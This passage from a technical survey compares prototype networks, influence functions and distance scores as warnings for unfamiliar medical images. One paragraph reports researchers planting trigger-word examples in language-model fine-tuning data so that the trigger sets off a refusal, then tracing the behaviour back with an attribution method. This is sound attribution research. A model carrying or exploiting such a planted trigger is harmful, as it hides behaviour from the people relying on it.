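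Such matches may not be rare. Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) warn in *Deep Prototype Learning*, a survey of prototypes in medical imaging, that prototypes can capture text markers on X-rays, image edges or coloured patches stuck to the skin rather than signs of disease. If the pneumonia prototype is a picture of one hospital's text marker, it will match a knee X-ray from that hospital as well as a chest X-ray.

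Some medical versions of ProtoPNet average the similarity scores of the few best-matching patches instead of using only the highest. With five patches, one accidental match at 2.4 and four similarities of 0.1 average 0.56. If the normal class still scores 0.1, the confidence drops from 91% to 61%. Averaging also lowers the score for a real finding small enough to fit in one patch.

In *Toward Scalable and Unified Example-based Explanation and Outlier Detection*, Chong, Cheung and colleagues (2020) tested how well ProtoPNet's confidence works as a warning. They trained it on photographs of ten kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and classrooms, then tested whether its softmax confidence could separate scenes from flowers. It did so with an AUROC of 85%, against 93% for an ordinary network. It was also slightly worse at picking out scenes with random strokes drawn over them (65% against 68%) and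 scenes with altered colours (68% against 69%). In these tests, the tendency to fall back to chance gave no practical advantage. Accidental matches could be part of the reason, but the experiment did not isolate their effect.

### An outlier score from sorted similarities

Chong and colleagues built a different network to both explain predictions and detect unfamiliar inputs. They first train an ordinary "teacher" network, then train a "student" to reproduce both the teacher's class probabilities and the true labels. The student classifies an input by comparing it with prototypes, which are whole training images. It starts with randomly chosen prototypes, and after each pass through the data it replaces the 30% that matter least to its predictions with other random images from the same classes. The explanation shows the prototypes most similar to the input, with heatmaps of the matching regions.

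The outlier score uses the same similarities, which lie between 0 and 1. The program averages the highest few and subtracts the average from 1. If the top three are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the outlier score is 0.2. If they are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, it is 0.7.

The table gives the AUROC for the simplest version of the student. One student learned to recognise the ten kinds of scene and had 100 prototypes. The other learned to tell whether a microscope image of tissue showed a tumour and had 40 prototypes.

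| Unfamiliar images | Teacher's softmax confidence | Closest prototype | 20 closest | All prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers, among scenes | 93% | 99% | 99% | 74% |
| Scenes with altered colours | 69% | 78% | 85% | 63% |
| Scenes with random strokes | 68% | 71% | 69% | 47% |
| Tissue with altered colours | 33% | 35% | 36% | 82% |
| Tissue with random strokes | 53% | 58% | 57% | 51% |

The results on scenes are encouraging, especially because the student was also more accurate than its teacher (83% against 80%). But flowers are an easy test, since Generalized ODIN, a specialised detector without prototypes, also reached 99% on them.

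The tissue results are much worse. An AUROC of 35% means that the recoloured images usually scored as *more* familiar than the real ones, so an alarm based on this score would mostly go off for the wrong images. Averaging over all the prototypes raised the AUROC to 82% but ruined the detection of flowers, probably because a familiar bedroom resembles only the bedroom prototypes, and including the 90 prototypes of other scenes makes it look unfamiliar. With only two classes, this matters less. More elaborate versions of the student ranged from 22% to 82% on the recoloured tissue. A developer who had never seen the recoloured images would have had no obvious way to choose the right setting. Hospitals get roughly this kind of colour change when a laboratory changes its stain.

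### Abstaining and rebuilding

PIP-Net, which Nauta and colleagues introduced in 2023, can abstain when it finds none of its prototypes. Each number in a patch's embedding stands for one prototype, so the network doesn't compare patches with stored lists of numbers. A softmax turns the numbers in the embedding into shares that add up to 1. A patch might belong 95% to one prototype, with the rest spread over the others. In training, the network learns to assign two altered versions of the same patch to the same prototype, which should make it less sensitive to colour and brightness.

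The weights from prototypes to classes are never negative, so each class score starts at zero and rises only when the network finds one of that class's prototypes. If it finds no prototypes from any class, every score stays near zero and the network can decline to answer. ProtoPNet's weights can be negative, so a class can score highest because the network found evidence against the others.

However, PIP-Net must still assign every patch to prototypes, because the patch's shares always add up to 1. It can abstain only if unfamiliar patches are assigned to prototypes that count towards no class, or are spread thinly over many prototypes. When Schlinge and colleagues retrained PIP-Net on 200 species of bird, only 858 of its 2,048 prototypes counted towards any species. But an unfamiliar patch may still be assigned to one of those 858, and it then counts as evidence, just as an accidental match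 does in ProtoPNet.

SimplEx, a method that Crabbé and colleagues introduced in 2021, works with an existing network. The developer chooses a set of example inputs, called the corpus. For each new input, SimplEx looks for the mixture of corpus embeddings closest to the input's own embedding. The shares in the mixture cannot be negative and must add up to 1, so an explanation might be "60% this scan and 40% that one". The distance between the best mixture and the input's embedding, called the residual, serves as a measure of how unfamiliar the input is.

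Suppose the corpus contains two scans with embeddings at (0, 0) and (10, 0). A new scan at (4, 3) is best approximated by 60% of the first and 40% of the second, which gives (4, 0) and leaves a residual of 3. A scan at (5, 0) is half of each, so its residual is zero. Both new scans are 5 away from their nearest example, so a nearest-neighbour alarm would treat them alike. Under SimplEx, the scan at (5, 0) counts as fully explained, which is reasonable if real patients fall between the two examples, as they might for a disease that worsens gradually, but mistaken if the gap is empty because the network has never seen anything like that scan.

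### Prototypes from the test stream

A hospital that buys a model often doesn't get its training data. Das, Wasalathilaka and colleagues (2026) designed *PROTON* for this situation. It collects its prototypes from the images that arrive after deployment. It works with medical vision-language models, which classify an image by comparing its embedding with the embeddings of written class names.

The program first uses softmax confidence alone. Whenever the model assigns an image to a class with a confidence of at least 0.7, the program stores the embedding under that class, keeping only the latest 100. Each class's prototype is the average of its stored embeddings. Once every class has five stored embeddings, the program also measures each new image's distance from the nearest prototype and combines this distance with the confidence. The distance gets more weight when the confidence scores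 start to vary more than usual, which Das and colleagues treat as a sign that unfamiliar images are arriving.

The test used photographs of the retina and a model called FLAIR. The familiar classes were healthy eyes and diabetic retinopathy. The table gives the AUROC for detecting three kinds of unfamiliar image.

| Unfamiliar images | Softmax confidence | PROTON |
|---|---|---|
| Two other eye diseases (semantic shift) | 53.9% | 62.7% |
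| Images from an ultra-wide-field camera (covariate shift) | 42.4% | 66.3% |
| Everyday photographs (far-OOD) | 76.4% | 84.5% |

The gain is largest for the new camera, whose images got confident predictions but had embeddings away from those of familiar images. On covariate shift with other models, PROTON improved the AUROC even more, from about 45% to 90% for chest X-rays and 84% for tissue images. It remains weak on eye diseases outside the model's two classes, with an FPR@95 of 79%. The new-camera result measures only whether PROTON detects the new camera, not whether the model's predictions are wrong.

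Using labelled familiar images would still work better if the hospital had them. On the new camera, *k*-nearest-neighbour distance to such images reached 70.8%, and Mahalanobis distance to class centres reached 68.6%. More detailed written descriptions of the diseases, without prototypes, reached 87.7%.

PROTON's prototypes also make poor explanations. Each prototype is an average of 100 embeddings, so no single image corresponds to it. A program could display the images those embeddings came from, but their labels are the model's own predictions, which no doctor has confirmed.

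The confidence threshold is supposed to keep unfamiliar images out of the store. It seems least suited to images from the new camera, which PROTON handles best, because those images are a problem when the model is confident about them. The AUROC for the new camera was 66.3% when familiar images made up 70% of the stream, 58.5% when they made up 30%, and 50.9% when they made up 10%, which is no better than guessing. A hospital that replaced all its cameras on one day could end up with prototypes of the new images.

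### When a prototype absorbs the abnormality

Le and colleagues describe a more direct form of this problem in methods that take their prototypes from the scan being examined. These methods look for abnormal areas without labelled examples of disease. The program extracts a few prototypes of "normal" tissue from the scan, rebuilds the scan from them, and marks whatever it cannot rebuild as abnormal. This approach is attractive for unfamiliar scanners because the prototypes automatically have the right contrast and brightness.

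The method works as long as the prototypes represent normal tissue. Suppose a brain scan has 100 patches, ten of which show a tumour. If all the prototypes represent healthy tissue, the tumour patches might be at a distance of 8 from the nearest one and stand out. If one prototype represents the tumour, that distance might drop to 1. The program then reconstructs the tumour as accurately as everything else, so the scan looks normal. A larger tumour is presumably more likely to be represented by a prototype, so the method could fail on the most serious cases. PROTON avoids this particular problem by scoring each image before storing it, but a run of similar images can still have the same effect.

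### Explaining and rejecting in medical imaging

Few medical prototype networks do both jobs. Le and colleagues found 486 studies up to November 2026 and analysed 101 of them in detail. Only four explicitly detect or reject unknown inputs. Two of these store several prototypes for each known class and reject an image that is far from all of them, and another does something similar for microscope slides. The fourth, ProtoASNet, grades the narrowing of a heart valve from ultrasound videos and can abstain. It is the only one of the four that also shows the user which parts of the image matched. (Le and colleagues chose the classification and segmentation studies for their new methods, so these numbers describe what researchers have designed, not what hospitals use.)

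In 98 of the 101 studies, the prototypes are deterministic: each is a single fixed point with no record of how much its class varies. A distance of 3 is large for a disease whose scans usually lie within 1 of the prototype, but ordinary for a disease whose scans spread out to 4, so the same threshold won't suit both. The remaining three studies store a spread as well as a centre, though Le and colleagues caution that storing a spread does not by itself produce well-calibrated uncertainty.

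Only 26 of the 101 studies show explicit explanations in the form of image parts or whole cases, and only four of those report results on data from a source not used in training. So there is very little evidence on how these explanations behave when the scanner or hospital changes, which is when a warning would be most useful.

### Whether the displayed patches are the real reason

A prototype explanation is faithful if it shows what the network actually used. The highlighted region has to be what made the similarity high, and the similarity has to be what drove the prediction. Only four of the 26 studies tested faithfulness, and none tested both conditions. One altered the pixels that its heatmap marked as unimportant and checked whether the similarity changed. The other three removed image regions or switched off prototypes and checked whether the prediction changed.

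Schlinge and colleagues ran a broader evaluation on ordinary photographs. For each of the five most similar prototypes in a bird picture, they drew a box around the pixels that the heatmap marked as most relevant, then added noise everywhere outside the box. If the heatmap was accurate, the similarity and the location of the best match should have stayed about the same. The results were mixed. PIP-Net did best, ProtoPNet was less consistent, and ProtoPool, a variant whose classes share prototypes, did worst. One cause of the changes is that each grid cell draws on a much wider area of the image than the displayed patch, so pixels outside the box can affect the match.

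They also found that most prototypes did not correspond to a single part of a bird. A prototype that seemed to represent a wing in one picture often matched other parts in other pictures, and ProtoPNet's prototypes in particular responded to general colour and shape. For a typical bird picture, about 1,350 of ProtoPNet's 2,000 prototypes had at least a tenth of the highest similarity. PIP-Net was far more selective, with about 68. If a familiar bird weakly resembles most of the stored patches, an unfamiliar animal of a similar colour may do so too, which would make low similarity less useful as a warning.

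Schlinge and colleagues used a coarser grid for PIP-Net than its designers did and shorter embeddings for the other two networks. Accuracy on birds and cars was 5 to 10% lower than originally reported, so better training might give cleaner prototypes.

An unfaithful heatmap does not affect an alarm that uses only the similarity scores, but it can mislead a person who looks at it. A doctor might see a patch of cloudy lung next to a stored patch of cloudy lung and accept the match, when the similarity in fact came from a text marker just outside the box.

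## Training-data attribution: which data a prediction rests on

Nearest neighbours and prototypes are cases that resemble the input. Training-data attribution is meant to find the cases that affected the output, which can be quite different ones. If a network reports pneumonia, the most similar training scan may have thousands of near-duplicates, so the network would have given the same answer without it. A single unusual scan that looks less like the input might have changed the answer.

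The direct way to measure how much a prediction depends on one training item is to remove the item, retrain the network and see how the prediction changes. To do this for every scan, a hospital with 100,000 scans would have to retrain 100,000 times. The influence function estimates all of these results from the network the hospital already has. It comes from the robust statistics of the 1970s, and Koh and Liang brought it to deep learning in 2017.

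### Deriving the influence function

A model's loss on an item measures how wrong its prediction for that item is. Training adjusts the model's parameters until the average loss over the training items is as low as possible. The gradient of an item's loss lists how fast that loss changes as each parameter increases. The curvature describes how quickly the average loss steepens as the parameters move away from the minimum.

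Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) give the derivation in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*. It has four steps:

1. At the minimum, the gradients of all the training items add up to zero.
2. Giving one item slightly more weight upsets this balance, so the minimum moves.
3. The distance it moves depends on the curvature. In a steep, narrow valley the parameters hardly shift, while in a shallow one they shift a long way. For each unit of extra weight, the shift is minus the inverse of the curvature times the item's gradient.
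4. The shift changes the loss on the query (the new input) by the query's own gradient times the shift.

Together these give:

influence = −(gradient of query's loss) × (inverse curvature) × (gradient of training item's loss)

Leaving out one of *n* items changes its weight by −1/*n*, so the estimated effect of removing it is its influence times −1/*n*. If the influence is positive, giving the item more weight would raise the query's loss, so the item is harmful to that prediction. For a photograph of samosas, Zhu and Cangelosi found that the most helpful training images were other samosas, while the most harmful included gyoza and apple pie.

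The formula is easy to check on a model with a single parameter. Suppose the model is a straight line through the origin, and the training data are *x* = 1, 2 and 3 with labels 2, 3 and 2. The prediction is the slope times *x*, and the loss is half the squared error. The best slope is (1×2 + 2×3 + 3×2) ÷ (1 + 4 + 9) = 14 ÷ 14 = 1. The line is 1 too low at the first two points and 1 too high at the third. Each item's gradient is *x* times the error (prediction minus label), so the gradients are −1, −2 and 3, which add up to zero, as step 1 requires.

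The curvature is the average of *x*², or 14/3, so the estimated change in slope from removing the third point is 1/3 × 3/14 × 3 = 0.21. Refitting the line to the other two points gives a slope of 1.6, a true change of 0.6. The estimate is poor because the formula assumes that the curvature stays the same after the removal, but the third point contributes 9/14 of it. The first point contributes only 1/14, and its estimated change is −0.07, against a true change of −0.08. In a dataset of 100,000 scans, most items are presumably more like the first point.

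The loss on a query depends on its true label, which a hospital doesn't have when the scan arrives. A warning system can use the model's own prediction as the label, or it can replace the gradient of the loss with the gradient of the prediction. The second option measures how much the prediction would change.

### The same ranking at a different magnitude

In the line example, the prediction at any *x* is a weighted sum of the three training labels. Each label's weight is *x* times the *x* of its training item, divided by 14.

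| Training item | Weight when predicting at *x* = 2 | Weight when predicting at *x* = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| *x* = 1 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| *x* = 2 | 0.29 | 1.43 |
| *x* = 3 | 0.43 | 2.14 |
| Sum of squared weights | 0.29 | 7.14 |

(Because the line misses every point by exactly 1, the weights are also the sizes of the estimated changes from removing each item.)

The prediction at 2 is well inside the training data, and the prediction at 10 is far outside it. The training items rank the same in both cases, so an explanation that lists the most influential items would be identical. The weights differ only in magnitude, and the sum of their squares is 25 times as large at 10. If the labels contain independent random errors of equal variance, this sum equals the variance of the prediction divided by the error variance. With label errors of about 1, the prediction has a standard deviation of 0.53 at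 2 and 2.7 at 10.

A list of the top *k* items therefore removes the warning, and so does scaling the scores to unit length, which gives weights of 0.27, 0.53 and 0.80 for both queries. Rescaling the embeddings to length 1 greatly improved detection for nearest neighbours, but here the length is what distinguishes the two queries.

However, the magnitude doesn't measure distance from the training data. At *x* = −2 the sum is 0.29, the same as at 2, although the training point nearest to −2 is 3 away. At *x* = 0.1, also outside the training range, the sum is only 0.0007, because all lines through the origin have similar values there. These figures are correct if the true relationship is a straight line through the origin. If the relationship bends beyond 3, the prediction at 10 could be much worse than you would expect from its variance.

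Statisticians call this sum, *x*² ÷ 14, the leverage of the point. For a model with many parameters, it becomes the gradient of the prediction, times the inverse curvature, times the same gradient again. In *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution*, Li, Li and Chen (2025) point out that it is the same quantity as "self-influence", the influence of an item on itself. They show that it grows for test images far from the training data. Their own aim is to guarantee that attribution rankings are stable, and very large values get in the way, so they cap a test image's self-influence at twice the highest value in the training set. In the line example the cap would be 1.29, and queries at 5 and at 50 would look the same. Anyone who wants a warning should read the number before the cap. (They also report an AUROC of 97% for self-influence, but that was for finding training images with wrong labels,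 not for detecting unfamiliar inputs.)

### Resampling without retraining

Schulam and Saria (2019) turned the magnitude into an uncertainty estimate in *Can You Trust This Prediction?* Their method, resampling uncertainty estimation, imitates the bootstrap, a standard statistical procedure. The bootstrap draws many new datasets of the same size from the original, with replacement, so some items repeat and others are left out. It refits the model on each new dataset and measures how much the prediction varies.

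Refitting a network that often takes a lot of computation, so Schulam and Saria use influence functions to estimate the parameters each refit would produce. Suppose a resample of the three points contains the first once, the third twice and the second not at all. Dropping the second point lowers the slope by an estimated 0.14, and doubling the third lowers it by an estimated 0.21, which gives an estimated slope of 0.64. An actual refit gives 0.74. The method estimates many refits this way, runs the query through each one, and uses the spread of the predictions as its score.

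With enough training data, the squared spread is close to a sum over the training items, in which each term is the model's squared error on the item times the item's squared weight in the prediction. In the line example all the errors are 1, so the sums are again 0.29 and 7.14. An item that the model misses by 3 counts nine times as much as one with the same weight that it misses by 1. The score can therefore be high because the query is far from the training data or because the model fits the relevant training items badly. Nearest-neighbour distance reflects only the first cause.

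Schulam and Saria tested the method on eight small regression datasets, such as the strength of concrete and the quality of red wine, using a network with one hidden layer of 50 units. They measured how well the score identified predictions whose error exceeded a tolerance, which they varied over a wide range. On most datasets and tolerances, it did better than three alternatives that also work on an already trained model. The first estimated the density of training data around the input, the second was the Laplace approximation, which is essentially the leverage, and the third resampled the data but ignored curvature. On data from a power plant, no method did much better than chance, with every AUROC below 56%.

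Deep ensembles gave a more realistic range of values for each prediction than the resampling method did. On a measure where lower is better, they scored 2.39 against 2.54 on housing prices and 1.18 against 3.02 on yacht drag. Schulam and Saria took the ensemble results from an earlier paper and did not tune their own network for each dataset, which may explain some of the gap. Their training and test items were random splits of the same datasets, so the experiment tests failure detection on familiar inputs and contains few cases like the query at *x* = 10.

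### Directions the training data leave open

An input can also be unfamiliar because it breaks a pattern that held throughout training. Suppose a model predicts a weighted sum of two features, but the features were equal in every training item: (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3). The data determine only the sum of the two weights. If that sum is 1, a model with weights 1 and 0 and a model with weights 0 and 1 fit the training data equally well, and both predict 2 for (2, 2). For (2, 0), the first predicts 2 and the second predicts 0.

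*Detecting Extrapolation with Local Ensembles* (Madras, Atwood and D'Amour, 2019) calls such predictions "underdetermined" and presents a method for finding them. Moving the parameters in a direction with almost no curvature hardly changes the training loss, so the moved model fits the training data about as well as the original. The method finds the high-curvature directions, removes them from the gradient of the query's prediction, and measures the length of what is left. A long remainder means that nearby models that fit the training data equally well give different predictions for the query. In the example, the flat direction raises one weight and lowers the other.

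The table compares this score with the two earlier ones for four inputs, using the same labels as before (2, 3 and 2). The curvature can't be inverted if some direction is flat, so programs add a small constant, called damping. The leverage column uses a damping of 1, and the resampling column has none because it makes hardly any difference there.

| Input | Resampling variance | Leverage | Local ensemble score |
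|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0 |
| (10, 10) | 7.14 | 6.90 | 0 |
| (2, 0) | 0.07 | 2.07 | 1.41 |
| (2, −2) | 0 | 8.00 | 2.83 |

Resampling flags (10, 10) but rates (2, 0) as safer than a familiar input. All the training gradients point along the direction in which both weights change together, so reweighting the training items can never move the model in the flat direction. The local ensemble score flags (2, 0) but misses (10, 10). Leverage responds to both kinds of input, but its values for the last two inputs depend almost entirely on the damping. Reducing the damping from 1 to 0.01 raises the leverage of (2, 0) from 2 to 200. Madras and colleagues argue that methods based on the inverse curvature break down when there are flat directions, and that the flatness these methods try to correct for is itself the sign of extrapolation.

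The last row also shows that a *small* influence can be a warning sign, since no training item has any influence on the prediction at (2, −2). *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) uses the strength of attribution in a similar way. Its method is for someone who has a trained model and a set of trusted samples, but not the training data. It computes the influence of the trusted samples on the model's output, using the model's own prediction as the label, to see whether any of them can explain that output. Influence may therefore need both an upper and a lower threshold, since large values can mean that the query stretches a known pattern and very small ones can mean that it falls outside the pattern altogether.

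Madras and colleagues first compared their score with a real ensemble of twenty networks, trained from different random starting points, on four datasets. Each input's score, averaged over the twenty networks, correlated with the spread of their predictions at 0.50 to 0.87. The score from a single network would probably be a noisier guide. They then added artificial features that were combinations of existing ones to these datasets, and broke the link between the new and existing features in some test items. Their method was better at detecting those items than nearest-neighbour distance, whether they measured distance between the raw inputs, all the network's internal activations or just its last hidden layer.

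Detection was much harder on photographs of celebrities. The networks were trained to predict one attribute on photographs in which a second attribute always matched it, so that, for example, every man wore eyeglasses and no woman did. When the two attributes did not match, the networks were wrong 90 to 98% of the time, compared with 1 to 6% when they did. The table gives the AUROC for detecting the mismatched photographs for four pairs of attributes.

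| Score | Male, eyeglasses | Male, hat | Attractive, eyeglasses | Attractive, hat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 74% | 68% | 46% | 43% |
| Nearest neighbour, last hidden layer | 59% | 52% | 48% | 50% |
| Local ensemble, gradient of loss | 77% | 68% | 45% | 46% |
| Local ensemble, gradient of prediction | 36% | 54% | 52% | 58% |

Neither version of the method is reliable. The version that does best on the first pair is worse than guessing on the last two, and the reverse is true of the other version. A user could have chosen the right version only by already knowing which pattern the photographs would break.

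The loss version follows softmax confidence closely, probably because of how it handles the lack of a true label. The program computes the score for every possible label and keeps the lowest. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, the gradient for the predicted label shrinks as confidence approaches 1. It contains a factor of 0.4 at a confidence of 0.6, but only 0.01 at a confidence of 0.99. An overconfident mistake therefore gets a low score and raises no warning. The same would apply to any attribution method that uses the model's own prediction as the label and treats a large score as a warning.

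### Attribution derived from uncertainty

*DAUNCE* (Pan, Ye and colleagues, 2025) does the reverse, deriving attribution from a measure of uncertainty, the disagreement between slightly different models. The method continues training many copies of a trained model, each on a random subset of the data with a small random disturbance, and records every copy's loss on each training item and on the query. A training item gets a high score if its loss tends to rise and fall with the query's loss across the copies.

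Suppose three copies have losses of 1, 2 and 3 on the query, and losses of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 on a training item. The covariance, which measures how far two quantities vary together, is 0.1. If another item's loss is 0.2 in all three copies, its covariance with the query is zero. Pan and colleagues show that, on average, the covariance approximates the product of two gradients and an inverse curvature in the influence function, without computing the curvature. The query's covariance with itself is the variance of its loss, here 1, which gives an uncertainty estimate from the same losses.

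Researchers often test attribution methods by retraining a model on many random subsets of its data. They add up the scores of the items in each subset and measure how well the totals rank the retrained models' outputs, with a rank correlation of 1 being perfect. On CIFAR-10, DAUNCE reached 0.13, which is low but higher than two popular methods that compress the gradients to save computation, and comparable to a careful version of influence functions. Adding more model copies improves the correlation by less and less, with an estimated ceiling of 0.16 from a fitted curve.

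The method also works on large language models. Pan and colleagues fine-tuned one on 20,000 mathematics examples, removed up to 3,000 that the method ranked highest, and retrained the model. Its accuracy dropped more than when they removed examples chosen by a rival method. Because the method only needs losses and a way to fine-tune, they could also apply it to OpenAI's GPT models through the public interface. They planted 500 examples in which a trigger word led to a refusal. When a query set off the refusal, the examples the method ranked highest consistently included planted ones.

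Pan and colleagues used correlation instead of covariance in all of these experiments, which measure how well DAUNCE finds influential data. Correlation stops training items with unusually large gradients from dominating the results, which raised the CIFAR-10 score slightly, from 0.124 to 0.130. But it also removes information about magnitude. If the three copies had losses of 10, 20 and 30 on the query, the covariance with the first training item would be ten times as large, but the correlation would still be 1.

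The improvement doesn't require this sacrifice. Correlation divides the covariance by the training item's variability and by the query's. Only the first division affects the ranking, because the second is the same for every training item. A program could therefore divide by the training item's variability alone, keep the same ranking, and still have a number that rises when the copies disagree about the query.

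### Deep networks and the assumptions of the derivation

The derivation assumes that training has reached the single lowest point of a bowl-shaped loss. The loss of a deep network has many low points, and developers usually stop training before reaching any of them. As Zhu and Cangelosi explain, the curvature can then be zero or even negative in some directions, and its inverse may not exist or may point the wrong way. Programs therefore replace the curvature with an approximation that is never negative and add damping. They also need shortcuts to save memory, since the full curvature matrix of a network with a million parameters has a trillion entries. With these changes, Zhu and Cangelosi obtained rank correlations of 0.43 to 0.50 on four image datasets, in the same kind of retraining test that Pan and colleagues used. The estimates therefore capture some of what retraining would do, but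 miss a lot.

Removing an item can also lead training to a different low point of the loss. Li and colleagues call this "basin hopping", and a formula based on the slopes around the current parameters can't predict it.

In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) offer a partial defence of influence functions. They trace the effect of an item's weight through every step of training, which doesn't require a bowl-shaped loss, and prove that under certain conditions the result approaches the influence function as training continues. In a test on the concrete data, the correlation between the two reached 90% late in training.

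Their proof leaves out any effect in the flat directions, where the result may depend on the path that training took. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that, on their regression task, the gradients of the outputs they measured had only a tiny component in these directions, which is reassuring for ordinary queries. But Madras and colleagues use a large component in the flat directions to recognise extrapolation, so the influence function could be least accurate for the inputs where a warning is most needed.

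### Sensitivity to random seeds

Two networks trained on the same data from different random starting points will differ, and so will their attributions. Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) measured how much this matters in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*. They removed each training image in turn and retrained from ten starting points, keeping five versions of the network from late in each run. To make this much retraining feasible, they used tiny training sets (150 handwritten digits and 500 small photographs). For each pairing of a training image with a test image, they computed a p-value, the probability of seeing an average effect at least as large as the one observed if the true effect were zero.

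The p-values averaged 0.33 for digits and 0.69 for photographs, whereas researchers usually require a value below 0.05. These figures are for the true effect of removing an image and retraining, so even a perfect estimate would have been mostly noise. When the starting point was fixed and only the order of the training data varied, the average for digits fell to 0.025, but for a larger network it was 0.79. Some pairs showed a consistent effect, and Nguyen and colleagues recommend trusting attributions only for those. Finding them requires a lot of the retraining that the influence function was meant to avoid.

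One method that Nguyen and colleagues tested compares the directions of the two gradients but ignores their lengths. Its scores were far more stable than the true effects, which they regard as overconfidence. For digits, the average p-value was 0.003 under changing starting points. Scaling gradients to unit length can therefore remove the sign that a query is unusual and make the explanation look more dependable than it is.

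Mlodozeniec and colleagues answer that leave-one-out retraining is "not broken, just noisy". For example, removing a scan might raise the loss on a query by 0.01 on average, while changing the random seed typically moves it by 0.1. The effect of removing the scan is real, but comparing two single networks would not reveal it. Detecting it with reasonable confidence would take about 800 networks trained with the scan and 800 without it.

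Mlodozeniec and colleagues propose to study how a training item changes the whole distribution of outputs over many training runs. In one example, they fitted a curve to a few dozen points and found the point whose removal shifted the average prediction the most. Removing the point next to it moved the average only modestly, but made the retrained networks disagree far more. Ordinary attribution would overlook this second point, although it kept the networks' predictions consistent. For a hospital, this method could be more useful than a list of similar cases, because it would identify predictions that depend on one or two scans. So far, however, the researchers have used it to find such training items, and its value for warning about new inputs is untested.

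Li and colleagues studied whether small changes in the training data could reorder the attributions. For a popular attribution method on CIFAR-10, they could not guarantee the order of any of the pairs they compared using ordinary distances, but they could guarantee 68.7% using distances adapted to the network's features. A missing guarantee doesn't prove that a ranking is unstable, since the bound may be too loose. But the bound widens as the query's self-influence grows, so the list of influential items is least dependable when high self-influence suggests that the input is unfamiliar.

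### The same examples for many queries

In the line example, the point at *x* = 3 is the most influential item for every query, and something similar happens with real data. *The Susceptibility of Example-Based Explainability Methods to Class Outliers* (Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues, 2024) examined four attribution methods on photographs of dogs and fish and on text messages labelled as spam or not spam. Most of the methods repeatedly gave the same few training items as explanations for unrelated queries. These were usually class outliers, items on which the model has a high loss because they look partly like another class. The images that came up most often were hard even for a person to classify.

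A training example with a large gradient scores highly whenever the query's gradient points in roughly the same direction. A reader who is shown the same blurry dog for a clear photograph of a dog and for something the model has never seen can't tell the two situations apart. Such examples may be worth looking at for other reasons. When Zhu and Cangelosi inspected the twenty handwritten digits with the highest self-influence, sixteen were mislabelled or ambiguous.

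Relative influence reduces the problem by penalising items that affect the model as a whole. In the dog and fish experiment, its explanations were less repetitive and resembled the query more closely (an average similarity of 0.68 to 0.76, against 0.50 to 0.52 for influence functions). Nematov and colleagues then tested whether the explanations were faithful to what the model had learned. They planted rules in the text messages, such as "every message in French is spam", confirmed that the model had learned them, and measured the share of items in each explanation that fell under the relevant rule. The share was 0.76 to 0.82 for influence functions but only 0.2 to 0.3 for relative influence, which had filtered out the messages that followed or broke the planted rule because they tended to have a high loss.

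Nematov and colleagues therefore advise against removing outliers altogether, since an ambiguous training item can be the right explanation for a similarly ambiguous query. The outlier then works as a warning if the reader can see that the query is ambiguous in the same way.

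## Distance against uncertainty: what each can and cannot detect

Distance scores and uncertainty estimates usually come from a network trained only to distinguish its known classes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that such a network often lacks the information needed to recognise anything else. Distance measures how far an input's embedding is from the training embeddings, and confidence measures how strongly the model favours one known label over the others. Neither measures whether the input came from a different source, and Li and colleagues think no adjustment to the scores can fix this.

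Suppose a network distinguishes pneumonia from normal lungs only by how cloudy the lungs look. A new disease that makes lungs equally cloudy will produce the same embedding as pneumonia. The distance to the training data will be small and the network's confidence high, although a radiologist might see the difference at once.

### Mahalanobis distance

Li and colleagues use Mahalanobis distance as their main example of a distance score. It measures how far an embedding is from the average of a class, relative to how much the training data vary in that direction:

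squared distance to a class = (*z* − *μ*) Σ⁻¹ (*z* − *μ*)ᵀ

Here *z* is the input's embedding and *μ* is the average embedding of the class. Σ is the covariance matrix, which gives how much each number in the embedding varies and how strongly each pair varies together. ᵀ is the transpose, which swaps rows and columns. The program computes this for every class and keeps the smallest result.

Suppose an embedding has two numbers, each with a variance of 1, and the correlation between them is 0.8, so they usually rise and fall together. If the class average is (0, 0), the points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are at the same Euclidean distance from it, but their squared Mahalanobis distances are 4.4 and 40. The second point is much more unusual because one number is high while the other is low.

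How well Mahalanobis distance detects unfamiliar images depends a lot on the network. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) compared similar image classifiers on the same unfamiliar images. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, the method wrongly accepted 58.2% of the unfamiliar ones for one classifier and 31.3% for another (the FPR@95). They traced the variation to the lengths of the embeddings, which differed more within and between classes than the method assumes.

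### Unfamiliar images with familiar embeddings

In their simplest experiment, Li and colleagues trained a network to classify photographs of airplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy. They then showed it dogs. Training had not required the network to distinguish dogs from cats, and the dogs' embeddings almost entirely overlapped with the cats'. Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing.

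To see how much a better score could help, Li and colleagues trained a linear separator on the embeddings of both familiar and unfamiliar images, an advantage no real detector has. They tested four networks trained on ImageNet with three collections of unfamiliar images. On the harder collections, the separator still could not clearly separate the two groups, and they call the remaining error irreducible.

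The best linear separator gives only an approximate limit on how well a detector can do, because a nonlinear detector can sometimes beat it. If familiar embeddings filled a ball and unfamiliar ones formed a shell around it, no flat boundary would separate them, but distance from the centre would do so perfectly. A curved boundary wouldn't help much with the dogs, though, because their embeddings lie in the same places as the cats'.

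A distance can fail to detect relevant information that an embedding contains. Li and colleagues found the directions in which the familiar and unfamiliar embeddings together varied most, and kept whichever number of them, between 32 and 256, performed best. Using only those directions raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average.

Distance can miss an input that is unusual in only one respect when the embedding has many dimensions. Suppose an embedding has 768 independent numbers, each following a bell curve with a variance of 1. The squared distance of a familiar input from its class average is then roughly 768, give or take 39. An unfamiliar input that is 5 standard deviations from the average on one of these numbers adds about 24, which is well within the normal variation. If the embedding had only 32 numbers, including the unusual one, the squared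 distance would normally be about 32, give or take 8, and an extra 24 would stand out.

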